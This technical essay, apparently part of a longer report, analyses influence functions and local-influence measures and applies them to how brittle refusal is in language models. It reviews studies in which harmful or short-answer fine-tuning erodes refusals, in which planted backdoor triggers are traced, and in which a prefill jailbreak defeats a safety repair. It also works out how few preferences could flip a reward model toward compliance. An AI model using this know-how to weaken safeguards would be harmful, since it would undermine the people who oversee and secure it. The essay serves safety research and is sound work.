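Near-copies cause a different problem, which statisticians call masking. As with the two hospitals that had long patient stays, each copy hides the other's influence. Adding a second point at x = 10, y = 5 to the regression makes the slope 0.375. Deleting either copy raises it only to 0.4, but deleting both raises it to 1.0.

The first-order estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. Each copy has an estimated effect of 0.013, so the estimate for the pair is 0.026, but the true effect is 0.625. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) extends the approximation to second order to handle groups better, which requires more computation.

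Tamara Broderick, Ryan Giordano and Rachael Meager ask how few data points one must drop to reverse a conclusion. This question suits a study of brittleness better than asking about the effect of any particular group. Because the first-order estimates add up, one can sort the points by influence and select from the top until their estimated total effect is large enough to reverse the conclusion. One then refits the model without those points. If the conclusion reverses, this proves that it was fragile, however crude the approximation used to select the points.

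Failing to find such a subset proves much less. For example, one might claim that the slope in the six-point data is below 0.5. Four of the points have a positive estimated effect, and dropping all four would raise the slope to only 0.42 according to the estimate. This suggests that no subset would overturn the claim, but dropping the two copies does.

Huang and colleagues applied this method in 2025 to leaderboards that rank language models by votes. Each voter compares two models' answers, and a statistical model called Bradley–Terry turns the votes into one score per model. They found that dropping a very small fraction of the votes could change which model came first. For example, if there are only two models and one wins 503 of 1,000 votes while the other wins 497, removing seven of the winner's votes reverses the order. The approximation also suits leaderboards because they have many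 votes and few scores to estimate, so a single vote usually has little leverage.

Alignment training often uses the same kind of data. Developers collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to them, which scores the language model's answers during training. One could estimate the smallest number of preferences that would have to be removed for the reward model to score compliance above refusal on a given request. But a reward model has far more parameters than a leaderboard, so the estimate would be less trustworthy and refitting would take more compute.

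### Making the calculation possible for a language model

The assumptions of the derivation don't hold for language models. Many different settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, so the Hessian has directions with zero curvature and can't be inverted. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the curvature can be negative in some directions.

The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. In a direction with curvature c, the formula then divides by c + λ instead of c. With λ = 0.01, a direction of curvature 1 is almost unaffected, while in a direction of curvature 0.0001 the multiplier falls from 10,000 to about 99. Damping keeps nearly flat directions from dominating the result, but the choice of λ partly determines which examples look influential.

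Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature. Their estimate measures something slightly different from the effect of deleting an example. It predicts the effect of training the finished model a little more on the example, or against it, while penalising changes to the model's current weights and outputs. This effect is well defined even for a model that never converged. But the estimate is local, and Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss large reorganisations of a network during training.

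The other obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which has 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion weights. Koh and Liang avoided computing the full matrix by using an iterative method that needs only the product of the Hessian and a vector at each step, but a large model may need thousands of steps for each behaviour studied.

Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which treats the layers as independent. It describes each layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have about 281 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have about 34 million together. A refinement, EK-FAC, keeps the main directions that K-FAC finds but re-measures the curvature along each one.

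The calculation also takes less compute if one first multiplies the gradient of the behaviour score by the inverse matrix. This step is done only once, and each training example then needs only a dot product between the result and its own gradient. Grosse and colleagues used these methods to study models with up to 52 billion parameters.

They checked EK-FAC against the results of the modified training problem, on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. It did about as well as the iterative method with a fraction of the computation, and better than a plain product of gradients with no Hessian. They did not check it against retraining without the example, because they thought retraining would take too much computation and would not closely match what the method estimates.

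In the 52-billion-parameter model, the influence on a typical response was spread over many training sequences. A few sequences had far more influence than the rest, but no small group accounted for the behaviour. This suggests that deleting any one pretraining document would rarely change a response. This finding does not show how much refusal depends on single examples, because Grosse and colleagues studied pretrained models, and refusal comes largely from the much smaller datasets used in alignment training.

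They also left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) measured the effect of this omission in a small language model. EK-FAC's accuracy score was 0.612 with the attention layers and 0.523 without them.

### A test that influence functions failed

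Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, gave a largely negative answer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. In their first task, the fine-tuning data mixed harmful and harmless examples. For each harmful response from the fine-tuned model, they looked for the training example with the most influence on it. They counted the result as correct if that example was harmful.

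Two of the methods, LiSSA and DataInf, approximate the inverse Hessian, and another leaves it out. For comparison, Li and colleagues included RepSim, which ignores gradients and looks for training examples that produce similar activity inside the model. These are the accuracies for Llama-2-7B:

| Method | 50% of data harmful | 25% harmful | 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product, no Hessian | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% |
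| LiSSA | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% |
| RepSim | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

A random choice would be right 8% of the time in the last column, so the gradient-based methods did no better than chance there. For a harmful response about insider trading, DataInf's top match was a harmless request for ways to recycle paper. RepSim was much better at finding one harmful example, but not at finding all of them. When 8% of the data was harmful, its top matches included only 51% of the harmful examples for Llama and 16% for Mistral.

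Results on the other tasks were similar. When Llama had to name the emotion in a sentence, the best gradient-based method matched test cases to training examples of the same emotion 33% of the time, compared with 88.5% for RepSim. On simple arithmetic problems, every method scored at least 98%. Li and colleagues also planted backdoors, which are trigger phrases that switch on harmful behaviour. The gradient-based methods traced a response to its trigger 72% to 73% of the time when the data contained one trigger, and 26% to 43% when it contained five. RepSim scored 100% in both cases.

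Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failure. The first is approximation error. If most directions have almost no curvature, the damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and the formula reduces to a plain product of gradients. That would explain why LiSSA and the method with no Hessian had such similar scores. The second is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, and the scores changed erratically during training.

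Their third and most fundamental reason is that changes in the weights do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama on harmless data moved its weights by a distance of 0.13 and changed its attack success rate by 0.24 percentage points. Fine-tuning on harmful data moved them by the same distance but changed the rate by 90.71 points. This argument is weaker than it looks, because two moves of equal length can easily have very different effects on refusal if their directions differ. An influence function for a behaviour takes account of direction as well as length, since it multiplies the change in weights by the gradient of the behaviour score.

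The test is also questionable because it does not measure what influence functions estimate. Li and colleagues assumed that the harmful examples were the most influential ones, and as a group they surely were, since fine-tuning on the harmless examples alone barely changed the model's safety. But if many harmful examples teach the same lesson, deleting any one of them may change very little, and a method that correctly gave that example a low score would fail the test. This cannot explain some of the failures, such as the match with paper recycling, but it does make the results stronger evidence against using influence scores to search for harmful data than against using them to predict the effect of a deletion. The study also did not include EK-FAC, so it is not a direct refutation of Grosse and colleagues.

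### Newer estimators

More recent work tries to avoid the inverse Hessian, or to explain why influence functions work at all when their assumptions are false. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inverse with a covariance. They take many noisy training steps from the finished model, with a pull back towards its original weights, and so collect a large sample of slightly different models. For each one they record the loss on a training example and the score of interest. The influence is

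−Cov(L(z, θ), m(θ))

for a score m such as the refusal margin. If the margin tends to be high in the models that fit z well, then z supports refusal. For small deviations, this agrees with the damped influence function, but it can also pick up effects that a purely quadratic picture of the loss would miss.

Kreer and colleagues tested their estimates by retraining an image classifier on many random subsets of its data and measuring how well each method had predicted the results. The new method matched EK-FAC, with a slight advantage on smaller datasets. It did worse than EK-FAC on a language model of 14 million parameters that was fine-tuned instead of trained from scratch, which they attributed to the difficulty of sampling. On the largest models they tested, with up to a few billion parameters, it was about 100 times faster, but they compared only speed on those models, not accuracy.

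The new method is still a derivative taken at the full dataset, so it still has the problem of high leverage. For the slope of the five-point regression, without the pull towards the original weights, it gives the same 0.048.

Two training runs on identical data can give different models, because the initial weights and the order of the examples are usually random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore try to predict how deleting training data changes the whole distribution of results over training runs. In a small regression task, they found a point whose deletion moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. A method that ranks points by their effect on the average prediction would have placed it below another point.

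That spread could matter a great deal for refusal. Suppose that the refusal margin on some request is normally distributed over many training runs, with a mean of 2. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 3 runs in 100,000 produce a model that is more likely to comply than refuse. If deleting an example raised the standard deviation to 2 without changing the mean, about 16 runs in 100 would produce such a model.

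Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that influence functions approximate a more exact method called unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example through every step of training. The proof does not require the loss to have a single minimum, so it partly explains why influence functions can work on neural networks. Unrolled differentiation tends to be more accurate in experiments, but it takes a lot of computation for long training runs. Their demonstrations used small networks, so the results may not carry over to refusal in a large model.

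### Fine-tuning examples that erode refusal

Fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples can undo a model's refusals. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a small harmful dataset raised Llama's attack success rate from 0.24% to 91%, and that mixing in many more harmless examples still left the rate at 90%. Harmless data can also weaken refusal on its own, and some harmless examples weaken it much more than others.

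Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for these examples by computing the length of each training example's loss gradient in the aligned model, a much simpler measure than an influence function. They drew three subsets of 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions with answers: those with the largest gradients, those closest to the median, and a random selection. They then fine-tuned the same models on each subset, sent them 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, and had another model judge the responses.

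| Fine-tuning data | ASR, Qwen-2.5-7B | ASR, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original aligned model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

All three subsets were the same size, so the differences come from which examples they contained. Bach and colleagues then turned the finding into a training method. They fine-tuned models on four datasets in succession, covering general instructions, school mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension. From each batch, their method kept the 20% of examples with gradients closest to the median, after excluding those with extreme losses.

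Averaged over the four stages, the attack success rate for Qwen-2.5 was 10.2%, compared with 36.7% for ordinary fine-tuning and 31.1% for a random selection. For Llama-3.1 it was 18.3%, compared with 44.2% and 31.9%. Task performance was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, or slightly better. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients made the models even safer but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

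The improvement also extended to HarmBench, a benchmark that includes both direct requests and jailbreak prompts. The method reduced the attack success rate against Llama from 27.8% to 5.0%, while a random selection reduced it to 17.2%. This is some of the more direct evidence that a measure computed on training data can help predict failures on hostile prompts, although the figure doesn't separate jailbreaks from plain requests.

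A gradient's length is a crude measure of influence because it includes neither the inverse Hessian nor the behaviour of interest. In the five-point regression, the point at x = 4 has the longest gradient, narrowly ahead of the one at x = 10, yet deleting the point at x = 4 does not change the slope. These limitations raise the question of why the measure worked so well.

Bach and colleagues suggest that large gradients arise where a new answer conflicts with what alignment training taught, so that learning it pulls the model back towards its pretrained state. Some of their measurements fit this idea. Models trained on the large-gradient examples produced outputs closer to the pretrained model's, and the gradients in the final layer pointed slightly more towards the pretrained model. The correlations were modest, between 0.18 and 0.41 in the parts of the layer that showed the effect most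 clearly. Capping gradient length alone during training helped little, with an attack success rate of 31.2% for Qwen-2.5, so large steps are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Their audit of the data found that answers in the large-gradient group averaged only 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the middle group and 201.7 in the group with the smallest gradients. Many were one-word classifications or short factual answers. Refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a response, and a very short answer trains the model on little else, so these examples may damage refusal because their answers are short. Comparing examples with different gradients but answers of equal length would help show whether gradient size or answer length is responsible.

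### Restoring refusal with an inverse Hessian

The algebra of influence functions can also repair a model. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, start with a model that has lost some of its refusals in fine-tuning and change its weights by

Δθ = H⁻¹ ∇L_harm

where L_harm is the loss on a set of harmful texts and H is the Hessian of the loss on harmless texts that the model should still handle well. Apart from its scale, this is the change that an influence function predicts for deleting the harmful texts from the training data, even if they were never in it.

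The inverse Hessian makes the update larger in directions where moving the weights has little effect on the loss on harmless text. Suppose two directions raise the loss on harmful text equally fast, but the loss on harmless text has a curvature of 10 in one and 0.1 in the other. The update moves the weights 100 times as far in the second direction. To reduce the computation, Bach and colleagues apply the method only to LoRA weights and build up an approximate inverse from a series of gradients.

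They fine-tuned three models on Dolly and tested them on 382 harmful requests. Fine-tuning raised the share of harmful responses from 1.4% to 25.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. The repair lowered it to 3.0%, compared with 8.1% for the best competing method. The repair also lowered the share from 24.7% to 1.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 21.4% to zero for Llama-2-7B. The repaired Llama-3.1 scored 76.5% on a test of school mathematics, up from 72.4% before the repair, while its loss on the fine-tuning task rose from 1.2 to 1.3. The repaired Qwen model also withstood random changes to its weights better, with a VISAGE score (the average safety of its perturbed copies) of 56.1 instead of 21.1.

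Bach and colleagues think the repair works because fine-tuning leaves a model's safety mechanisms largely intact but moves them to less influential parts of the weight space. As evidence, they report correlations of 0.77 to 0.995 between the losses on harmful texts before and after fine-tuning, and much lower correlations for harmless texts. These correlations are weaker evidence than the success of the repair, because a correlation doesn't detect a uniform shift. If fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful text by the same amount, the correlation would be 1, even though the model had become more likely to produce all of them.

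The repair was much less complete against a jailbreak that supplies the first few words of a compliant response. This attack succeeded 78.4% of the time against the fine-tuned Llama-3.1, 63.0% against the repaired model, and 47.4% against the original model before any fine-tuning. The update had restored most refusals of direct requests, but they still depended on how the response began.

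## Measuring local influence in weights and inputs

An influence function estimates what happens when one training example gets slightly more or less weight. Cook (1986), in *Assessment of Local Influence*, extended the idea to small changes in any part of a statistical model, including its predictor values and its assumptions about noise. Cook argued that because models are approximations, an analyst should worry if a minor change to one seriously alters the results. Applying this approach to a language model means perturbing its weights or input directly, which requires no access to the training data.

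### Likelihood displacement

Let ω be a list of perturbations, and let ω₀ be the value that leaves the model unchanged. In a regression, ω could hold a weight for each observation, so that ω₀ is a list of ones. Refitting the model under ω gives new parameter estimates θ̂(ω). Cook's likelihood displacement is

LD(ω) = 2[L(θ̂) − L(θ̂(ω))]

where L is the log-likelihood of the original model, the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed data. LD measures how much worse the new estimates fit. In a linear regression with known noise, it equals the sum of squared changes in the fitted values divided by the noise variance. For a deletion, this is p times Cook's distance.

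LD has its minimum, zero, at ω₀. Its slope there is also zero, so one has to look at its curvature. In a direction l of unit length, the curvature is

C(l) = 2 |lᵀ Δᵀ L̈⁻¹ Δ l|

where L̈ is the Hessian of the log-likelihood, and Δ records how the perturbation changes its gradient. The direction with the largest curvature is the combination of small changes that displaces the estimates fastest. Cook thought that this direction might be the most useful result of the whole method.

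One of Cook's examples is a regression on 45 flocks of snow geese, which relates each flock's true size, counted from photographs, to an observer's estimate by eye. The largest curvature was 14.37, compared with 2 for a simple random sample. In the direction of that curvature, flocks above the regression line tended to have the opposite sign from flocks below it, and flocks with large residuals had the most weight. The regression assumed equal noise for all flocks, but the scatter grew with flock size, so the diagnostic had detected a doubtful assumption rather than a single bad observation.

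For a change in the weight of one observation, the curvature is

Cᵢ = 2(1 − hᵢ)² p Dᵢ

where hᵢ is the leverage and Dᵢ is Cook's distance. Cook compares two observations that have the same Cook's distance but leverages of 0.95 and 0.01. Their curvatures are 0.02 and 6.9. The five-point regression shows the same disagreement:

| x | Cook's distance | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
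| 3 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 17.25 | 0.44 |

Deleting the point at x = 10 has by far the largest effect, but the point has only the third-largest curvature. If all five weights vary together, this point has the smallest component in the direction of largest curvature. Halving its weight raises the slope only from 0.40 to 0.44, and reducing the weight to a tenth of its original value raises the slope to 0.65. The slope approaches 1 only when the point's weight is close to zero.

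As Cook put it, a locally influential observation must also be globally influential, but the reverse need not hold. A language model could likewise tolerate small changes to a component but lose its refusals if someone removed it. Local influence and Cook's distance agree when leverage is low, because the factor (1 − hᵢ)² is then close to 1. *A diagnostic procedure based on local influence* (2004) shows that the two measures are asymptotically equivalent, meaning they agree in the limit of very large samples.

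### The choice of units

In the Royal Statistical Society discussion published with Cook's paper, R. M. Loynes objected that the curvature depends on how one writes the perturbation. If an analyst writes each observation's weight as (1 + ω)/2 instead of ω, the possible models are the same, but every curvature falls to a quarter of its former value.

Cook replied that rescaling all the weights equally does not change the direction of largest curvature, so the same observations still stand out. Rescaling one weight by 10 and another by 100 would change the direction, and Cook thought it should, because that is a different perturbation. David Cox added that the method makes sense only if ordinary distance between values of ω is meaningful. Cook agreed, but thought a more general theory could remove this requirement.

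Neural networks need such a theory because their weights have no natural units, and the layers of many networks can be rescaled without changing the outputs. For example, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 makes the first layer's gradients ten times smaller and the next layer's ten times larger. Comparing raw gradients would make it look as if the sensitivity had moved from one layer to the other.

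### The perturbation manifold

Zhu, Ibrahim and colleagues (2007), in *Perturbation selection and influence measures in local influence analysis*, measure the size of a perturbation by how much it changes the model's probabilities. They treat all the perturbed models as points on a surface, the perturbation manifold, with ω as the coordinates. Coordinates are not distances. A degree of longitude, for example, is much shorter near the pole than at the equator. A metric converts coordinates into distances, and Zhu and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix:

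G = E[s sᵀ], where s = ∂ log P(Y | ω) / ∂ω

Here Y is the data and E is the average over the data that the model predicts. A small step δ has squared length δᵀGδ. A step that hardly changes the probabilities is short, however large the numbers in δ.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on growth measurements from 298 infants, who had different numbers of visits. Perturbing the assumed variance of one infant's measurements changes the model more if that infant had more visits, and G measures this difference. Two infants, one with four visits and one with five, against an average of almost 11, did not stand out by Cook's curvature. After the researchers rescaled the perturbations using G, both were among the four most influential. The fitted growth curves for these four differed substantially from the data.

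The paper also defines a first-order measure for any quantity f whose slope at ω₀ is not zero. In direction h it is

FI(h) = (hᵀ∇f)² / (hᵀGh)

This is the squared change in f per unit of squared distance on the manifold. Changing the units of ω changes the gradient and the metric in ways that cancel, so FI stays the same. Zhu and colleagues proved that this holds for any smooth, reversible change of coordinates.

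Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the measure to image classifiers. A classifier with K classes gives a matrix G of rank at most K, but the perturbation may have millions of dimensions. Most directions then have zero length, and G has no inverse. They therefore keep only the directions that change the class probabilities, and the result still does not depend on the units of the original perturbation.

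### Calculating FI for a language model

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply this measure in *Breach in the Shield* to language models and to vision-language models, which also accept images. They call it FI, for first-order local influence. FI uses the Fisher information as its metric but is a different quantity.

The calculation starts by treating the next token as a choice among K outcomes. These could be all the tokens in the vocabulary, but Dai and colleagues usually use a few relevant ones, such as the answers A, B, C and D. For refusal, one could sort tokens into refusing, hedging and complying. The perturbation ω can apply to weights, pixels or the embedding of a token. The quantity of interest is

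f(ω) = −log P(y\*)

where y\* is the outcome that the unperturbed model considers most likely. FI is then the limit of

[f(ω) − f(ω₀)]² / (distance from ω₀ to ω)²

as ω approaches ω₀ along whichever path makes the ratio largest. For a short step δ, the numerator is approximately (∇fᵀδ)² and the denominator is δᵀGδ. Doubling δ multiplies both by four, so only its direction matters. The ratio is largest when δ is proportional to G⁻¹∇f, which gives the closed form

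FI = ∇fᵀ G⁻¹ ∇f

To deal with the missing inverse, Dai and colleagues follow Shu and Zhu. For each outcome y, they take the gradient of log P(y) and multiply it by √P(y). These K vectors are the columns of a matrix B, and G = BBᵀ. A singular value decomposition, B = VΛUᵀ, separates the directions that affect the outcomes (V) from the strength of their effects (Λ). Leaving out the directions with no effect gives

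FI = ∇fᵀ V Λ⁻² Vᵀ ∇f

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, G would be as large as the full curvature matrix, but B has only about 67 million entries when there are four outcomes.

In practice, Dai and colleagues mostly perturb far fewer values at once, such as a single weight or pixel. For a weight, G is a number and FI is the square of f's slope, divided by G. A pixel has three colour values, so G is a 3 × 3 matrix. Computing FI for all the pixels of one image took 0.38 seconds on a single graphics processor.

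The FI of a weight depends on the prompt, so in the preprint of the same paper, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) average it over a dataset to get one value per weight. For longer responses, they compute FI at each token position, averaging over the tokens the model might have written before it. They then take the mean over the first L positions, or a weighted mean in which later positions count less. Their experiments with written responses used the first five positions and ten sampled responses per prompt. Five positions may suit refusal, which depends heavily on how a response begins.

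### The ceiling on FI

The closed form has a consequence that limits what FI can measure. Let a(y) be the rate at which log P(y) changes as ω moves in some direction. In that direction,

FI = a(y\*)² / Σ P(y) a(y)²

with the sum running over all outcomes. Probabilities add up to 1, so Σ P(y) a(y) = 0, and any gain in the probability of y\* has to come from the other outcomes. Let p be the probability of y\*. For a given a(y\*), the denominator is smallest if all the other outcomes change at the same rate, −p·a(y\*)/(1 − p). The denominator is then p·a(y\*)²/(1 − p), and therefore

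FI ≤ (1 − p)/p

Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.8, hedges with probability 0.15 and complies with probability 0.05. The ceiling is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The table compares several hypothetical weights by their effects on the outcomes' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. It also gives the length of the gradient of f, which Dai and colleagues call the Jacobian norm.

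| Effect of raising the weight by 1 | FI | Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal logit rises by 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Refusal logit rises by 100 | 0.25 | 20 |
| Refusal logit rises by 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| Hedging logit rises by 1, compliance logit falls by 1 | 0.053 | 0.1 |
| Hedging logit rises by 100, compliance logit falls by 100 | 0.053 | 10 |
| Compliance logit rises by 1 | 0.053 | 0.05 |

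FI depends on how a weight divides its effect among the outcomes, but not on the size of the effect. It was designed to be unaffected by the units in which a weight is measured, and a weight with 100 times the effect is mathematically the same as an ordinary weight measured in different units, so FI can't distinguish the two. This is a serious limitation for measuring brittleness, because a small change to the weight with the larger effect could end a refusal while the same change to the other does almost nothing.

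Statistical tests are also designed not to depend on the units of the parameter. Zhu and colleagues show that for one family of perturbations, the largest FI equals the score statistic, which tests whether the model needs an extra parameter to fit the data. When f is −log P(y\*), FI is the score statistic for a single observation, the model's most likely outcome.

FI is even less informative when there are only two outcomes. Any change in the probability of the chosen outcome requires an equal and opposite change in the other, so every weight that affects these probabilities has an FI of exactly (1 − p)/p. If the outcomes are refusing and complying, this equals e⁻ᵐ, where m is the refusal margin, so FI only restates the margin. For the earlier Models A and B, with margins of 6 and 2, FI would be 0.0025 and 0.135 for every such weight.

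Perturbing many numbers together has a similar result. A perturbation can reach the ceiling if it can shift the K probabilities in K − 1 independent ways. A whole layer of weights can nearly always do this, so comparing layers by FI would usually give a tie. Even the three colour values of one pixel are enough for a question with four possible answers, provided their effects are independent.

The pixel values in the preprint exceed this ceiling. In its example, the vision-language model Qwen-VL identifies the decomposer in a diagram of an ocean food web. It gives the bat star a probability of 0.72 and kelp 0.28, so no pixel should have an FI above 0.39, but the reported values reach 4.9. The published version uses the same objective and mentions no rescaling, though its text no longer gives these two figures. The discrepancy could come from an undocumented rescaling or from probabilities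 that do not add up to 1, for example if the calculation used each answer's probability over the whole vocabulary.

Because of the ceiling, a weight's average over prompts mostly reflects those on which the model had low confidence. A prompt with p = 0.5 can contribute up to 1 to the average, but one with p = 0.99 only about 0.01. Like the saturating refusal probability, FI depends on the model's confidence.

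### Jacobian norm, saliency and SNIP

Dai and colleagues compare FI with three simpler measures. The Jacobian norm is

‖∂f/∂ω‖

It keeps the size of the effect, but it depends on the units of ω. Saliency multiplies the slope for the predicted outcome by the combined slopes for the others, and is zero unless the signs show a trade-off between them. SNIP, which researchers developed for removing unneeded weights from networks, multiplies each weight by its slope:

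‖ω ⊙ ∂f/∂ω‖

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

The slope of log P(y\*) depends on the logits of all the outcomes, because log P(y\*) itself does. This weakens Dai and colleagues' objection that the Jacobian norm and SNIP ignore the probabilities of the other outcomes. They point out that a model that gives its answer a probability of 0.9 is more secure than one that chooses the same answer with a probability of 0.3 when the alternatives have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2.

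They also argue that only FI is invariant to a change of coordinates. This is true if one allows every smooth change, but SNIP is also invariant to rescaling individual weights. Measuring a weight in units ten times smaller makes its value ten times larger and its slope ten times smaller, so their product stays the same. SNIP therefore solves the problem of units for individual weights without discarding the size of their effects. It estimates the effect of changing a weight by a given fraction of its value.

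### Zeroing weights

In their main test on weights, Dai and colleagues zeroed the weights with the highest FI and compared the damage with that from zeroing randomly chosen weights. They tested Qwen2-7B on questions from MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions with four possible answers each. Zeroing the 2% to 3% of weights with the highest FI lowered performance by up to 75%. On geography questions, zeroing 1% brought accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. Zeroing a random 5% often made almost no difference.

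They also tested written answers to general instructions. The following table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won against GPT-3.5 Turbo, after a correction for the length of its answers:

| Model | Intact | 6% zeroed, high FI | 6% zeroed, random | 10% zeroed, high FI | 10% zeroed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 43 | 38 | 41 | 9 | 42 |
| Llama3-8B | 42 | 40 | 38 | 0 | 12 |
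| Llama2-7B | 42 | 32 | 40 | 0 | 19 |
| Qwen2-7B | 41 | 3 | 35 | 3 | 20 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 14 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 |

When 10% of weights were zeroed, choosing them by FI clearly did more damage than choosing them at random. At 6%, the difference was large for Qwen2-7B, small for Llama2-13B and slightly reversed for Llama3-8B. Some of the random results are erratic. For example, Llama2-13B won 34% of comparisons with 8% of its weights zeroed at random, but 42% with 10% zeroed. For the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-13B, too, the methods differed little until many weights were zeroed. Its accuracy at recognising actions was 89% with 3% of weights zeroed by FI and 91% with 3% zeroed at random. At 15%, the accuracies were 25% and 68%.

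These results show that FI is better than choosing weights at random, which is a low standard. Dai and colleagues did not compare it with the Jacobian norm or SNIP in this test, so a simpler measure might have found weights that were equally or more damaging. FI also describes the effect of very small perturbations, whereas zeroing changes each weight by its full value, which FI does not take into account. Since 1% of a model with 7 billion weights is 70 million weights, the test gives little evidence about whether a behaviour depends on a few of them.

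### Masking pixels and perturbing embeddings

The tests on inputs do include the other measures. For images, Dai and colleagues masked the ten pixels each measure ranked highest and tested the models on MMBench, a set of questions about pictures. For text, they perturbed the 0.1% of embedding dimensions each measure ranked highest and tested the models on MMLU. The next table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over four categories of question in each test. Lower accuracy means the measure found inputs to which the model was more sensitive.

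| Inputs perturbed | Pixels, Qwen-VL | Pixels, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Pixels, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Embeddings, Pythia-1B | Embeddings, Qwen2.5-3B | Embeddings, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 93.1 | 93.1 | 29.0 | 76.7 | 82.3 |
| Random | 73.2 | 92.5 | 92.8 | 28.8 | 76.0 | 81.8 |
| Highest SNIP | – | – | – | 26.2 | 66.9 | 74.6 |
| Highest saliency | 70.5 | 76.9 | 79.0 | 25.1 | 62.7 | 74.5 |
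| Highest Jacobian norm | 69.1 | 75.9 | 77.9 | 24.5 | 62.3 | 74.6 |
| Highest FI | 45.2 | 74.0 | 75.9 | 24.0 | 60.8 | 73.7 |

FI has the lowest average in every column. On Qwen-VL, the oldest of the three vision-language models, its average is 24 points below the Jacobian norm's. On the other models the gap is two points or less, and the results have no error ranges. For most purposes, the Jacobian norm would have led to the same conclusions about those models.

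The pixel results also raise some doubts. The accuracies before masking are identical for the 3B and 7B models in all four categories, which may be a copying error. The preprint describes the masked areas as patches and the published version calls them pixels, but the Qwen-VL figures are nearly the same in both, even though masking ten patches removes much more of an image than masking ten pixels. And if nearly all pixels tie on four-answer questions, as the formula implies, the ranking must depend partly on numerical details or on a calculation that differs from the published one.

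The Pythia results show little because the models were barely better than guessing before they were perturbed. The preprint tested four Pythia models, with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same four subjects. FI gave the lowest accuracy in 13 of 16 cases, but many of the scores were close to or below 25%. For the smallest model, saliency lowered accuracy on business questions to 0.2%, compared with 11% for FI. A score that far below chance probably means the model had stopped choosing sensibly among the answers or had begun to favour a wrong one.

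In the food web example, Dai and colleagues also varied the prompt. Asking Qwen-VL to consider every detail raised the FI of pixels across the image, and asking it to focus on the main objects lowered it. They interpret this as a change in the model's sensitivity, but FI would also fall across the whole image if the second prompt made the model more confident, because higher confidence lowers the maximum possible FI for every pixel. Even with the second prompt, masking the two pixels with the highest FI led to a wrong answer.

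### Protecting weights when merging models

Model merging combines the weights of two fine-tuned models to get the abilities of both, but it can damage what each had learned. Dai and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the highest-FI weights of each model at their original values. They merged a model trained for mathematics, which scored 61.6% in that subject, with one trained for medicine, which scored 72.4% in its own. The table shows the merged model's average accuracy over both subjects.

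| Merging method | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the weights | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| Task arithmetic | 58.7% | 58.6% |
| TIES, protection in step one | 58.1% | 59.5% |
| TIES, protection in step two | 58.1% | 58.4% |

Task arithmetic adds together each model's changes from their common base model. TIES first removes some of those changes, then resolves conflicts between the rest. Protecting weights helped by about one point in the better cases and not at all with task arithmetic. Dai and colleagues used separate validation data to choose the share of weights to protect, between 1% and 10%. Protecting too many made the merged model worse, because each protected weight comes from only one of the two models.

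### What FI would need to measure refusal

These experiments measured accuracy, similarity to earlier answers and text quality, but none tested refusal or jailbreaks. A weight that a model needs for geography questions may have nothing to do with refusal. Zeroing weights could even make a model look safer, since a model that can no longer write coherent text can't give useful help with a crime.

Replacing −log P(y\*) with the refusal margin would not fix this. With two outcomes, FI would be 1/[p(1 − p)] for every weight that has an effect, or about 405 for Model A and 9.5 for Model B. Model A would then have the higher FI, whereas it had the lower one under the original objective. FI does not depend on how easily a change in the weights could alter the margin under either objective.

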